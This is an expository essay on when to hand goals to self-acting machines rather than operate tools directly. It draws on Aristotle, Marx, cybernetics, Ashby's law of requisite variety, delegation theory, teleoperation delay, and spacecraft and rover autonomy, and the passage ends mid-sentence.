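# Delegating Goals to Self-Acting Machines or Keeping to Simple Tools

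## What distinguishes a tool from a self-acting machine

A tool, such as a hammer, bicycle or hand loom, works towards a goal only while a person directs each use of it. A person can instead hand the goal to a self-acting machine, which selects and carries out actions without further direction once someone has started it. These machines range from a timer that switches off an oven to a software agent that plans a journey and buys the tickets. The choice between the two comes up in philosophy, control engineering, economics and law. It is hardest when the person is far away, asleep, ill or too slow for the work, because a tool is then useless and a machine acts with nobody there to correct it.

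The distinction is at least as old as Aristotle's *Politics*, where it appears in a discussion of how to run a household. Aristotle wrote that some instruments are lifeless, like a ship's rudder, and others living, like the pilot's look-out man. He considered a servant an instrument that ranks above all the others. He then imagined that every instrument could do its own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others", like the moving statues of the legendary craftsman Daedalus or the tripods of the god Hephaestus, which entered the assembly of the gods of their own accord. If a shuttle could weave and a plectrum play the lyre with no hand to guide them, he wrote, master workmen would need no servants, and masters no slaves.

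Aristotle's remark helps to explain why households kept slaves. He was not calling for them to be replaced, and in the next chapter he argues that some people are slaves by nature. But his reasoning also applies outside a slaveholding household. A master needs a servant because ordinary instruments need someone to guide them, so an instrument that needed no guiding would replace the servant. Aristotle also did not separate obeying from anticipating, which are different abilities in practice. An instrument that obeys carries out an order it has received, while one that anticipates acts before the order comes, so somebody must have built into it a way of working out what its owner would have wanted.

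### Energy, sensing, decision and goal

Any piece of work needs a source of energy, a way of sensing current conditions, a decision about what to do next, and a goal. A weaver at a hand loom supplies all four. Devices differ in which of these they take over, and writers have drawn the line between tools and machines in different places.

*Tools and Machines*, an encyclopedia article by Mitcham and Mackey, says that tools need both energy and guidance from a person, while machines in the modern sense need only guidance. A cyclist pedals and steers, while a driver only steers. Mitcham and Mackey conclude that because the driver commands more power with less effort, the driver has a duty to think harder about what is going on. Their distinction differs from the one between tools and self-acting machines. A car with a driver is a machine by their test, but in this report it is still a tool because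 the driver directs every turn.

Karl Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, thought the source of power was the wrong test for telling a machine from a tool. By that test, a plough drawn by oxen would be a machine, while Claussen's circular loom, which wove 96,000 picks a minute with one labourer working it, would be a mere tool until someone connected it to a steam engine. An ass drove the spinning machine that John Wyatt brought out in 1735, but Wyatt did not mention the ass when he described it as a machine "to spin without fingers".

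Marx distinguished tools from machines by whether a worker or a mechanism handles the tool. He defined a machine as a mechanism that, once set in motion, uses its own tools to perform the operations a workman used to perform with similar ones. At a spinning wheel, the foot only drives the wheel while the hand does the spinning, and machinery took over the hand's work first. This removed a limit set by the body. Marx remarked that spinners who could manage two threads at once were almost as rare as two-headed men, whereas the spinning jenny had 12 to 18 spindles from the start.

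The worker still had to watch the machine and correct its mistakes by hand, so Marx's definition covers machines that take over the operation and leave the sensing to a person. He went on to describe devices that took over some of the watching too, such as the stop that halts a power loom as soon as the shuttle runs out of thread. Such a loom senses one condition and has one response to it, which shifts a little of the sensing and deciding from the worker to the machine.

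Marx also replied to Aristotle, whom he called the greatest thinker of antiquity. He argued that self-acting looms had arrived and that, in the factories of his day, they had become the surest way to lengthen the working day. Aristotle's inference holds for the master, who needs fewer workers, but whether the servant benefits depends on who owns the machine and what they use it for.

The philosopher Paul Dumouchel writes in *Desiring Machines* (2021) that a tool extends or continues a bodily action such as pushing, hitting, piercing or grasping, and lets people do better what they can already do to some extent. The media theorist Marshall McLuhan had earlier treated the wheel as an extension of the feet and clothing as an extension of the skin (described in Brey 2000). If a tool continues a bodily action, it stops when the body stops, as a hammer does when someone puts it down.

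Marx, though, asks who performs the operation, while Dumouchel asks what the device adds to a person's own powers. A crane lifts loads that no group of people could lift, but an operator directs it throughout. A timer only turns a switch, which any child could do, but it does so in an empty house. How far a device exceeds human powers is therefore a poor guide to whether it acts by itself. Dumouchel gives his own example in *Conversation with Paul Dumouchel*, an interview by Huby and Ervas (2025). Drawing on the philosopher Paul Humphreys, he observes that instruments in genomics and astrophysics collect and handle more data than any human being could, while scientists still judge which results are information and which are noise.

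That leaves sensing and deciding as possible distinctions. A device is a tool as long as a person does both each time it is used.

### A greenhouse on a freezing night

Suppose someone grows tomatoes in a greenhouse and wants them to survive the winter. Four arrangements would work. In all four, the owner sets the goal and the heat comes from fuel or mains electricity, but they differ in other respects.

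| Arrangement | What senses the cold | Who or what decides when to heat | What the owner must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-lit stove | The owner | The owner, on the spot | Be there, notice the cold, light the stove, feed it and put it out |
| Timer on a heater | Nothing | The owner, in advance | Guess the cold hours, reset the timer when the weather turns, keep up the fuel |
| Thermostat on a heater | A thermometer | The thermostat, by a fixed rule | Choose the temperature, keep up the fuel, find out when a part has failed |
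| System with one instruction, to save the crop | Whatever instruments it has | The system | Say what counts as saving the crop, and set limits on money and means |

The stove is a tool even though the owner supplies none of the heat, which further supports Marx's view that the source of energy does not distinguish a tool from a machine. Of the arrangements, the stove also requires the most attention from the owner, who cannot leave on a night when frost is possible.

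With the timer, the owner can go to bed. The owner decided at dusk to run the heater from ten until six, and the timer only carries out that decision. If the frost comes at eight, the plants freeze because the heater is still off. On a mild night, the heater burns fuel when the plants don't need heat.

A thermostat lets the owner leave for longer because it responds to the temperature in the greenhouse, so the owner doesn't have to guess the weather. But it can still only turn the heater on or off. If a storm breaks a pane and the heater runs all night without holding the temperature, the thermostat can't do anything else.

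The system with the single instruction could heat the air, close the vents, cover the plants, order more fuel, give up one bed to keep the others warm, or pick the fruit early. A gardener with the same instruction would have the same freedom. The owner has less to do during the night but must think more beforehand, because "save the crop" leaves open whether half a crop is enough and whether the fuel may cost more than the tomatoes are worth.

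A device that measures the temperature and displays advice to light the stove, but leaves the lighting to the owner, falls between the stove and the thermostat. Writers on artificial intelligence call the corresponding kind of program "tool AI", and the kind that would light the stove itself "agent AI". Autonomy, meaning how much a machine decides without a person, is a matter of degree.

### Feedback and purpose

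Feedback lets the thermostat stand in for an absent owner in a way that the timer cannot. The classic account is a short essay by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived.

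In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to classify behaviour only by what an object does to its surroundings and what outside events do to the object, ignoring how it works inside. They call behaviour active if the object itself is the source of the energy in its output, which rules out a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event.

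Many machines fail this test. A roulette wheel is designed to move without purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands do not move toward any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but someone can also fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism passes the test because reaching the target is part of how it runs.

The greenhouse timer belongs with the clock. It could perhaps go instead in the class that the essay calls purposeful without feedback. The essay's examples of that class are a machine that someone has aimed at a lamp but that cannot sense light, and a snake that strikes at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to alter the strike. In either class, nothing that happens in the greenhouse after dusk changes what the heater does.

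Feedback in the sense that matters here is negative feedback: the margin of error between the present state and the goal controls the behaviour. For the thermostat, write T* for the temperature that the owner has chosen and T for the temperature that the thermometer reads. The error is

e = T* − T

and the rule is to switch the heater on when e rises above a small margin and off when it falls below the same margin with a minus sign. With T* at 5 °C and a margin of one degree, the heater comes on at 4 °C and goes off at 6 °C. The warmth that the heater produces reaches the thermometer, reduces the error and so ends the heating. The owner does not have to know how cold the night will be, how badly the glass leaks or whether a visitor has left the door open. Each of these shows up as a larger error, and the same rule deals with it, up to the power of the heater. The timer needed a forecast where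 the thermostat needs only a measurement.

Feedback can also go wrong in ways that a timer cannot. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light. If it overshoots badly, it makes a stronger correction and overshoots further on the other side, and the swings grow until it misses the light altogether. They compare this with patients with a diseased cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to the mouth, so that the water spills. A greenhouse heater also overshoots, but mildly. It stays hot for a while after the switch opens, so the air drifts past 6 °C before it cools. A thermometer in the wrong corner is a more serious problem for the tomatoes. It may read 5 °C while a bed by the door freezes, and the rule will then leave the heater off, because it corrects only the error that the thermometer registers.

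Some feedback includes prediction. A cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be. An ordinary thermostat follows the present temperature, as the amoeba in the essay follows a source. A system that used the weather forecast could start warming the soil in the afternoon, which might save the plants if the heater is slow and the frost is sudden.

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purpose by behaviour that an outside observer can see, so a thermostat can have a purpose without wanting anything. They separated this definition from the older doctrine of final causes, in which a later event is supposed to bring about an earlier one. A thermostat responds to the present gap between the actual and set temperatures, and the whole process can be as deterministic as a falling weight. They admitted that their definition of purpose was vague, and a critic could fairly complain that observers may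 interpret almost anything as directed to a goal. Feedback is easier to identify. If someone opens the greenhouse door on a cold night, a heater on a thermostat will run for longer, while a heater on a timer will not.

The word "purposeful" still suggests more than the definition supports. The thermostat contains a set temperature, which the owner chose by turning a dial. The owner's goal is to keep the tomatoes alive. If disease killed every plant in November, the thermostat would keep heating the greenhouse until March, whereas anyone who cared about the crop would stop. A machine can serve a goal it does not have because a person has found a measurable state that goes together with the goal and has built or set the machine to maintain that state. The machine serves the goal only as long as the two go together.

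### Delegation, and what the owner hands over

Feedback explains how a machine maintains a state. The most exact vocabulary for the relation between the machine and the person who relies on it comes from Falcone and Castelfranchi's (1999) paper on software agents, *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*. In their sense, A delegates an action to B when A wants it done, B can do it, and A counts on B to do it as part of A's plan for reaching a goal. Here A, the delegator, is the owner of the greenhouse, and B may be a gardener or a thermostat.

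They spell this out as a set of conditions. The owner wants the frost kept out, believes that B can do it and will do it in time, and prefers to have it done through B. These conditions amount to trust. Deciding to rely on B adds two goals, that B achieve the result and that the owner not do the job personally. The last goal creates the risk, because an owner who relies on the thermostat stays in bed, and if the owner is wrong about what it can do, the crop is lost.

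All six conditions describe the owner's state of mind. At this basic level, B need not agree to anything or even have a mind, and Falcone and Castelfranchi say that a thinking agent can delegate to an unthinking one. When B can think, they also require the owner to believe that B intends to do the task. They reserve a fuller form, with a request, an acceptance and a commitment, for parties that can make agreements, such as the owner and a hired gardener. The thermostat can therefore fully meet the basic definition of a delegate without having a goal of its own.

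What A hands over is a task, which they define as a pair

τ = (α, g)

where α is an action and g the state of the world that results from it. The two come together. Whoever delegates an action thereby delegates some result of it, and whoever delegates a result delegates at least one action that will produce it, possibly an action that the delegator has never thought of. An owner who sets the heater to run from ten until six has specified α and hopes for the right g. An owner who asks for the crop to be saved has specified g and may learn about α in the morning.

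In closed delegation, A specifies the task completely and B only executes it, while in open delegation A names only an abstract action or a result and B must fill in the rest. The timer is about as closed as delegation gets, and the system that has to save the crop is open. The thermostat is better counted as closed. Its owner gives it only a result, 5 °C, but its designer has already fixed the one means and the rule for using it, so there is nothing left to choose.

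Delegation can also be open about when to act. "Light the stove if need be" leaves B to judge when the need has arisen, whereas "Light the stove if the thermometer falls below 5 °C" states the condition in full. Even a stated condition may take some judgement to test, such as deciding which thermometer to use and how many minutes the reading must stay below 5 °C. Falcone and Castelfranchi hold that delegation to an autonomous agent is never completely closed, because the agent must at least monitor and adapt its own movements as it goes. The owner must decide separately whether to check the result, leave that to B or a third party such as a neighbour, or have nobody check it.

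They also distinguish between reasons for delegating. A's dependence is weak when A could do the task but would rather not, and strong when A could not do it. An owner who lives beside the greenhouse and dislikes getting up at three in the morning depends weakly on the thermostat. If the same owner is in hospital in another city, the dependence is strong, even though the thermostat's task is the same. A delegator may also depend strongly on a machine because they lack up-to-date local knowledge, expertise, the speed to react in time, or a physical skill that needs a control loop on the spot. Falcone and Castelfranchi expected software agents to be useful mainly in cases of strong dependence, and less for sparing people boring work.

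Open delegation becomes necessary when the delegator cannot do the task and also cannot say in advance what doing it will involve. Strong dependence alone does not require it, although Falcone and Castelfranchi's paper leans towards the view that it does. The greenhouse owner in hospital cannot light a stove, but a thermostat may be all that the tomatoes need, and using a thermostat is not open delegation. Strong dependence does not always call for a self-acting machine either. Nobody can lift a steel girder by hand, and the usual answer is a crane with an operator in the cab. Falcone and Castelfranchi themselves trace open delegation to the delegator's ignorance of the world and how it will change. The greenhouse owner, for example, did not foresee the broken pane, and no rule about switching a heater covers it.

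The drawback of openness is that the result may not be what the owner had in mind. Falcone and Castelfranchi write that the more able an agent is to solve problems and choose between alternatives, the less quickly and passively it obeys, and the more likely its solution is to differ from what the delegator expected. Some differences are welcome, as when a good gardener who was told to hold 5 °C runs low on fuel and covers the plants instead. A gardener who judged the crop a waste of the owner's money, let it freeze and saved the fuel would also be acting for the owner's benefit, but on an interest the owner had never mentioned. Aristotle's instruments that anticipate the will of others could do both. Falcone and Castelfranchi consider only agents with no goals of their own, so in their account the conflict arises even when the delegate is doing its best to help.

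An owner at home who dislikes what the system is doing can go out and light the stove. An owner in hospital can't, and so has the strongest reason to let the system choose how to reach the goal, even though they are least able to correct a bad choice. The question is when such strong dependence on a system justifies giving it that freedom.

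## The case for delegation when people are absent

The greenhouse owner in hospital cannot see the plants or light the stove. A camera and a remote switch would solve both problems, so distance alone does not rule out a tool. But pictures and commands take time to travel, and someone has to be awake to watch the pictures and send the commands. The owner can either accept that delay for every action or decide what to do before leaving and have a machine carry out the decisions.

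### Decisions made in advance

Someone who is present looks first and decides afterwards, while someone who expects to be away has to decide first. At dusk the owner settles what to do at each temperature the night may bring, such as switching the heater on at 4 °C and off at 6 °C. The result is a rule that pairs every observation with an action:

a = f(o)

Here o is what the machine observes (the temperature, and whether the heater is already on) and a is the action. The owner chooses f at dusk, without knowing o. At three in the morning the thermostat reads o and carries out f(o). It applies the owner's judgement from several hours earlier to an observation the owner could not have had then.

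The thermostat needs only a fully specified rule to serve its owner's goal "remotely", as Falcone and Castelfranchi put it. How much an owner must leave unspecified depends on how the machine gets from an observation to an action, which it can do in roughly three ways.

In a fixed sequence, the only observation is the time on a clock. In a feedback rule, the observation is a measurement of what the owner cares about, or of something close to it. With a planner, nobody writes out f. A person supplies a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of what each action does, and the machine searches for a series of actions that leads from the present state to the goal. The person has still decided a good deal in advance, because the plan can only use actions on the list.

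NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, has driving modes that correspond fairly well to these three. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the distance the rover had driven in each mode by 11 December 2025.

| Driving mode | What happens if there is a rock on the path | Total distance | Longest distance in one Martian day | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
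| Follow the path sent from Earth | The rover drives on | 9.9 km | 93 m | 82 m an hour |
| Follow the path, but check the ground | The rover stops | 0.26 km | 39 m | 91 m an hour |
| Steer around hazards | The rover takes another route | 31.9 km | 403 m | 93 m an hour |

In the first mode, the rover does not adjust its driving for rocks, but the sequence is not fixed in every respect. On almost all its drives, the rover also compares successive camera images to measure how far it has actually moved, since its wheels slip in sand.

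### How many surprises a rule can answer

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby found a way to count the disturbances a rule can handle. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he set up a game between two players, a disturbance, D, and a regulator, R. D chooses a row of a table, then R sees the choice and picks a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome.

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
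|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

If R wants the outcome a, R can get it every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Ashby calls such a list of replies a strategy. R could write the list down before the game, hand it to a clerk and go home, just as the greenhouse owner leaves the replies to the thermostat.

If R always plays α, the outcomes are b, a and c, so they vary as much as the disturbances do. If R has only α and β, R can secure a against the first two moves but not against the third. Ashby proved the general result for tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice. With r possible disturbances and c possible replies, the number of different outcomes can't be smaller than r/c. Nine disturbances and three replies leave at least three outcomes, however well R plays. If we measure each variety as a logarithm, the division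 becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(replies)

This is the law of requisite variety. The greenhouse timer has only one response, so what happens to the plants depends on the weather. The thermostat has two, but neither works when a storm breaks a pane. A planner that can also cover the plants still has another option.

Having more responses helps a regulator only if it has the information to select the right one. Ashby also states the law of requisite variety this way: a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. A planner with twenty remedies does little better than a timer if its thermometer is broken, because it has no reading on which to base the choice.

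However, the law seems to rule out simple control systems that work. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet still finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. The thermostat also copes with a leaky roof and an open door using only "on" and "off".

Ashby's own extension of the law explains part of this. If up to k disturbances lead to the same outcome while R's response stays the same, the minimum also falls by log k. Thick glass raises k, because many kinds of weather then leave the greenhouse equally warm. The leaky roof and the open door are a different case. They have the same remedy, so they count as one disturbance for the thermostat. The bacterium and the thermostat also choose between their two actions repeatedly, and a long series of such choices can take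 a great many forms.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law a limited tautology and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook other ways to control a system. Ashby had already said that the law does not depend on experiment and concerns only how one can fill in a table. It is therefore useful for ruling machines out, because a rule with one reply can't handle two surprises that need different remedies, however well the machine is engineered. But a machine with enough replies may still choose badly, so satisfying the law is not a reason to trust it.

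### Remote control with a delay

A person could avoid this forecasting by keeping the tool and working it from a distance. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the early experiments on this with remote manipulators, mechanical hands that copy the movements of a distant operator's hand.

In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell asked operators to grasp a small block with a remote hand that could move in two directions, and delayed the signals by up to 3.2 seconds. Under certain circumstances, they could predict how long a task would take with a delay from measurements made without one. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, went on to more complex tasks and reported that most operators adopted the same strategy without being told to. They made a movement, stopped, waited to see its result, and then made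 the next one.

This "move-and-wait" strategy avoids the trouble that Rosenblueth and colleagues described in the machine that overshoots a moving light. An operator who keeps correcting while looking at an old picture corrects errors that the hand has already put right, and so creates new ones. An operator who waits acts on a picture that is up to date, but pays with time. In outline,

T ≈ T₀ + N × (reaction time + delay)

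where T₀ is the time the task takes without delay and N is the number of times the operator has to stop and look. Take a job that needs ten seconds and five corrections, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. With a delay of 3.2 seconds, it takes 27 seconds. With a delay of 20 minutes, it takes an hour and 40 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting. Later trials with a 3.5-second delay showed that the waits pile up in the final positioning, where the work needs most precision.

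Driving works the same way. Suppose a rover moves at 4 cm a second, a person looking at its pictures can be sure of the next 5 m of ground, and a signal takes 20 minutes to make the round trip. The rover drives for 5 ÷ 0.04 = 125 seconds, then stands still for 1,200 seconds while its pictures go to Earth and the next command comes back. Each 5 m therefore takes 1,325 seconds, so the rover covers about 14 m an hour. If it steers itself and never stops, it covers 0.04 × 3,600 = 144 m an hour, more than ten times as far.

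For a speed v, a clear distance d and a round trip T, the average speed under move-and-wait is

v ÷ (1 + vT/d)

The loss depends on vT/d, the ratio of the distance the rover could have driven during one signal round trip (48 m here) to the distance a person can clear in advance (5 m). On the Moon, where the round trip takes about 2.6 seconds, the same rover would still cover 141 m an hour under move-and-wait, so there would be little reason to delegate the steering. On Mars, if a person could clear 100 m at a time, the rover would cover 97 m an hour, so better maps can partly substitute for self-steering.

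A signal's round trip to Mars often takes longer than 20 minutes. In December 2025 the planet was 362 million kilometres away, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, and a signal took about 20 minutes each way. With a 40-minute round trip, a rover driven by move-and-wait in 5 m steps covers only 7 m an hour. A person who can send only three commands in two hours is a very narrow channel in Ashby's sense, however well they drive.

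### When the situation won't wait

Move-and-wait works because a parked rover will still be in the same place 20 minutes later. Some tasks don't allow a pause. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study of remote surgery with delays of up to 2.5 seconds, operators guiding a robot arm along a path also began to move and pause, so the experimenters had to impose a time limit and a pace to stop them.

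Nature can impose a pace too. Suppose somebody on Earth tries to balance a tall machine on the Moon, and any lean doubles every second. After t seconds the lean has grown by a factor of 2^t, and over the 2.6 seconds of the round trip that is

2^2.6 ≈ 6.1

If a machine on the Moon is leaning two degrees when it sends a picture, it is leaning twelve degrees by the time the correction arrives. Any error left by that correction grows sixfold again before anyone can fix it. Waiting for a better picture lets the lean grow further. With a controller inside the machine that reacts in a tenth of a second, the lean grows by only about 7 percent before the controller responds.

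How long a delay such a task can tolerate depends on how quickly the error doubles and how many times it can double between the smallest lean the operator can notice and the largest one the machine can recover from. If the error doubles every second, the operator notices two degrees, and the machine can recover from eight, the delay has to stay under two seconds. An operator on Earth could not do this task on the Moon, because a radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to get there and back. A stronger motor or a sharper camera would allow a longer delay, but each extra doubling adds only one second.

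Nobody on Earth could have steered Ingenuity, the small helicopter that flew to Mars with Perseverance. By October 2022 it had made 32 flights totaling 3,467 seconds in the air, or about 108 seconds each. Even when Mars is at its closest, a signal takes about three minutes to reach Earth, so a typical flight was over before the first picture of it could have arrived.

Delay only slows work with a tool if the situation stays the same until the operator can respond, and the slowdown can be calculated. If the situation changes too quickly for that, a tool is useless beyond some distance, and the only options are to use a self-acting machine or not attempt the task.

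### What the rovers have shown

NASA (2026) announced that on 11 October 2026 Perseverance had driven farther than any other vehicle on another world. Verma (2026) gives its odometer reading as 45.22 km in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*. Perseverance took under six years, while the previous record holder, Opportunity, took nearly 15 to cover slightly less. Perseverance's self-driving system, AutoNav, maps the ground ahead from camera images and picks a route between points that people have chosen. Popular Science's *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover sets distance record* reports that Perseverance drove itself for 90 percent of the distance, compared with about 5 percent for Opportunity and its twin, Spirit. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) gives a figure of 6.2 percent for Curiosity, which landed in 2012.

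Maimone and colleagues also say that the rover did over 90 percent of its driving autonomously, but in their breakdown by mode it was free to steer around hazards for only 75 percent of the distance. The larger figure probably includes stretches where the rover examined the ground while following a path sent from Earth. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, wrote more exactly that the rover had used AutoNav to evaluate 88 percent of its first 17.7 km. By either measure, the distance far exceeds the most that any earlier rover had managed, which was 2.4 km by Opportunity over its whole life.

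It's harder to say how much of the speed comes from delegation. Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* calls the comparison with Opportunity unfair, because Opportunity ran on sunlight and Perseverance runs on plutonium. But Curiosity is also nuclear-powered, and Perseverance passed Curiosity's total distance in May 2025, in a third of the time. Maimone and colleagues credit this partly to a faster computer, which made the self-driving possible, and partly to a plan that allows long drives between sampling sites. The team has also sometimes put driving ahead of science. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team cut science activities to a minimum in 2022 to reach an ancient river delta over 5 km away.

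The hourly speeds are the most surprising part of the record. Perseverance averaged 93 m an hour when it steered itself and 82 m an hour on paths from Earth, a gain of only about an eighth, where the worked example gave a factor of ten. People don't really drive a Mars rover 5 m at a time. They study the pictures, send a path for the day and look at the result afterwards, so the rover seldom stands waiting in the middle of a drive. The gain comes from how far it can go before it runs out of ground that people have checked. On its best day it followed a path from Earth for 93 m, and on its best day of self-steering it covered 403 m. That drive was part of a record 411.7 m, which took about 4 hours and 24 minutes according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover Driving Record*. (JPL is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the rover for NASA.)

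The difference in speed is larger on rough ground. Perseverance crossed a boulder field about half a kilometre wide in roughly a third of the time that other NASA rovers would have needed, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*. This is an estimate, since no other rover has tried to cross that field.

Universe Today quotes Mark Maimone, who helps lead the team that operates the rover, as saying that it broke the record by "making its own decisions about the path". The rover plans its own path between waypoints, but people on Earth choose the waypoints and the rocks to visit, mark zones it must avoid, and set limits on its tilt and wheel slip. The team that does this and looks after the arm, drill and wheels has had up to 60 engineers.

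In December 2025 the team delegated part of the route planning as well. Engineers gave Anthropic's AI model Claude orbital images, slope data and what they had learned from years of driving, and it produced the waypoints for two drives. The rover covered 210 m on 8 December and 246 m on 10 December, as JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports. Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked over 500,000 variables. They also changed the route slightly at a narrow corridor between sand ripples, because they had ground-level pictures that the model lacked.

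This second delegation has little to do with absence. The model worked on Earth, beside people who could plan the route themselves and who read its plan before anything moved, so they depended on it only weakly. The benefit was saved labour. According to Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, the engineers expect to halve their planning time. AutoNav, by contrast, works where nobody can review its decisions in time. The same drive used one program that proposed a route for people to approve and another that acted without approval, and the time a signal takes to make the round trip largely explains the difference.

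### Two older spacecraft

In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent control the Deep Space 1 probe. Controllers sent it goals instead of the usual detailed list of timed commands. The program made a schedule, carried it out and diagnosed faults that engineers had simulated. When one of these faults made a thruster appear stuck shut, the program switched to a way of steering that didn't need that thruster.

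The experiment also ran into a fault that nobody had simulated. On the second day, two parts of the program got stuck waiting for each other, so it never sent the command to turn off the main engine. Controllers noticed, stopped the run and met the remaining goals with a six-hour run a few days later. Remote Agent could plan around a broken thruster because its designers had included thrusters in its model of the spacecraft, but it had no model of its own errors. People had chosen the goals and the simulated faults, and they could still stop the program. They had time to do so because the probe was cruising through empty space.

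The two Voyager probes, launched in 1977, rely on a much simpler system called fault protection, a set of stored rules that switch equipment off, or switch to a spare, when a reading goes outside its limits. In January 2020, Voyager 2 missed a planned turn, which left two systems that use a lot of power running at once. The fault protection turned off the science instruments to save power. A signal then took about 17 hours each way, so no response from Earth could have arrived for about 34 hours. The rule kept the probe safe in the meantime, and engineers then decided which system to shut down and when to turn the instruments back on. A fixed rule with a few possible responses was enough because a spacecraft in deep space faces few kinds of unexpected problem, and switching something off is the right first response to many of them.

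### Surprises outside the rule

These cases support delegation only when the rule covers the surprises that arise and waiting for a person would do more harm than a wrong action.

Perseverance has run into several unexpected situations that its rules did not cover. In late 2024 it reached a stretch of ground so bland that the software could not find features to track from one image to the next. The software failed 34 times over those 75 m, which was 42 percent of all such failures in the mission, and the failures cut short the drives on two days. For the next drive, people relaxed the rule that stopped the rover when measurements failed, so that it needed a successful measurement only once every 20 m. They knew that the ground was firm and that the rover was designed to be able to free itself even after turning its wheels in place for 20 m. Stopping had delayed the rover by a few days, but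 the rule was sensible, because Spirit had driven into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again.

A rule can also be too cautious. When Perseverance landed, its software would not drive up slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit that engineers had based on another rover's worst performance in pure sand. For two months in 2024 the rover could not steer itself at all, because the ground was too steep or too rocky. After thousands of simulations, Verma writes, the team raised the limit to 24 degrees and reduced the clearance the rover must keep under its belly. Delegation still required human judgement about slopes, but people could exercise it on Earth and take months over it.

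The worst surprises are the ones a machine cannot detect. Curiosity's self-driving software avoided large obstacles but not the small, sharp rocks that began to punch holes in the wheels early in the mission. The team largely gave up self-driving because of the wear, according to JPL's *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel*. The rover had not stopped to wait for advice because nothing in its measurements indicated that those rocks were a problem.

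Voyager 2 had a similar problem. It was programmed to switch to its spare radio receiver if no command arrived for a week, because its designers took a week's silence as a sign that the main receiver had broken. In April 1978 the main receiver was working, but the controllers had neglected to send anything. The probe switched to the spare, which turned out to be faulty, and soon after it switched back, the main receiver failed for good. A week later the same rule switched the probe to the spare again, and engineers learned to work around the fault. The rule could not distinguish neglected commands from a broken receiver, so the first switch was unnecessary, but it saved the mission when the main receiver did fail.

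For the owner in hospital, whether the second condition is met depends on the action. If a pane breaks at midnight, the whole crop may die while the system waits for an answer, whereas covering the plants unnecessarily would do almost no harm. The case for letting the system cover them by itself is strong, and it would be just as strong if the owner were at home but too ill to get up. Spending a month's wages on fuel is different, because a mistake could cost the owner more than losing the tomatoes would.

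Sometimes a surprise falls outside every rule the owner can think of, and waiting would be ruinous too. The owner's absence then rules out a tool, but it is no reason to think a machine would cope. Ashby's other way to block a disturbance is passive, like a tortoise's shell, which needs no information about what will hit it. Before going into hospital, the owner could fit thicker glass or grow plants that survive frost.

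## The case for delegation when people cannot act themselves

The greenhouse owner can also be at home, a few steps from the stove, and still be unable to save the crop. Falcone and Castelfranchi list three kinds of incapacity as reasons for strong dependence: a person may be too slow, physically unable to act, or without the knowledge or skill the task takes. They concluded that agents for such people need autonomy and initiative. The owner is physically unable to act when unconscious or kept in bed by a fever.

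The list omits people who can do the task but won't keep to what they decided. Suppose the owner resolves one evening to spend no more than £50 on fuel, then sees the plants wilting during the night, spends £200, and regrets it the next morning. The owner had the strength, time and knowledge to keep to the limit, but would have done better to leave the fuel to a machine with a fixed budget.

### A pilot who passes out

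*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over the Arizona desert and his F-16 fighter went into a dive. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called out "altitude" and then "pull up", while his instructor, in another aircraft, radioed for him to recover. The dive continued until the instructor's third call, when the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the rate it had been falling, the aircraft would have covered 3,000 feet in under three and a half seconds.

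The recorded voice gave the correct advice, but the pilot was unconscious and could not follow it. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) add in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that warnings also fail pilots who are awake, because a pilot may not recognise the warning or may fly the wrong manoeuvre, and false alarms reduce trust.

Auto GCAS has no sensor for consciousness. Its designers used the pilot's inaction as the sign of incapacity, which meant finding the moment by which any alert pilot would have acted. The system keeps projecting the path that a recovery would follow if it began immediately, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. A car heading for a wall gives a simpler version of the calculation. At speed v, with brakes that slow it at a rate a, the car needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. If the wall is at distance d, the time left in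 which braking can still prevent a crash is

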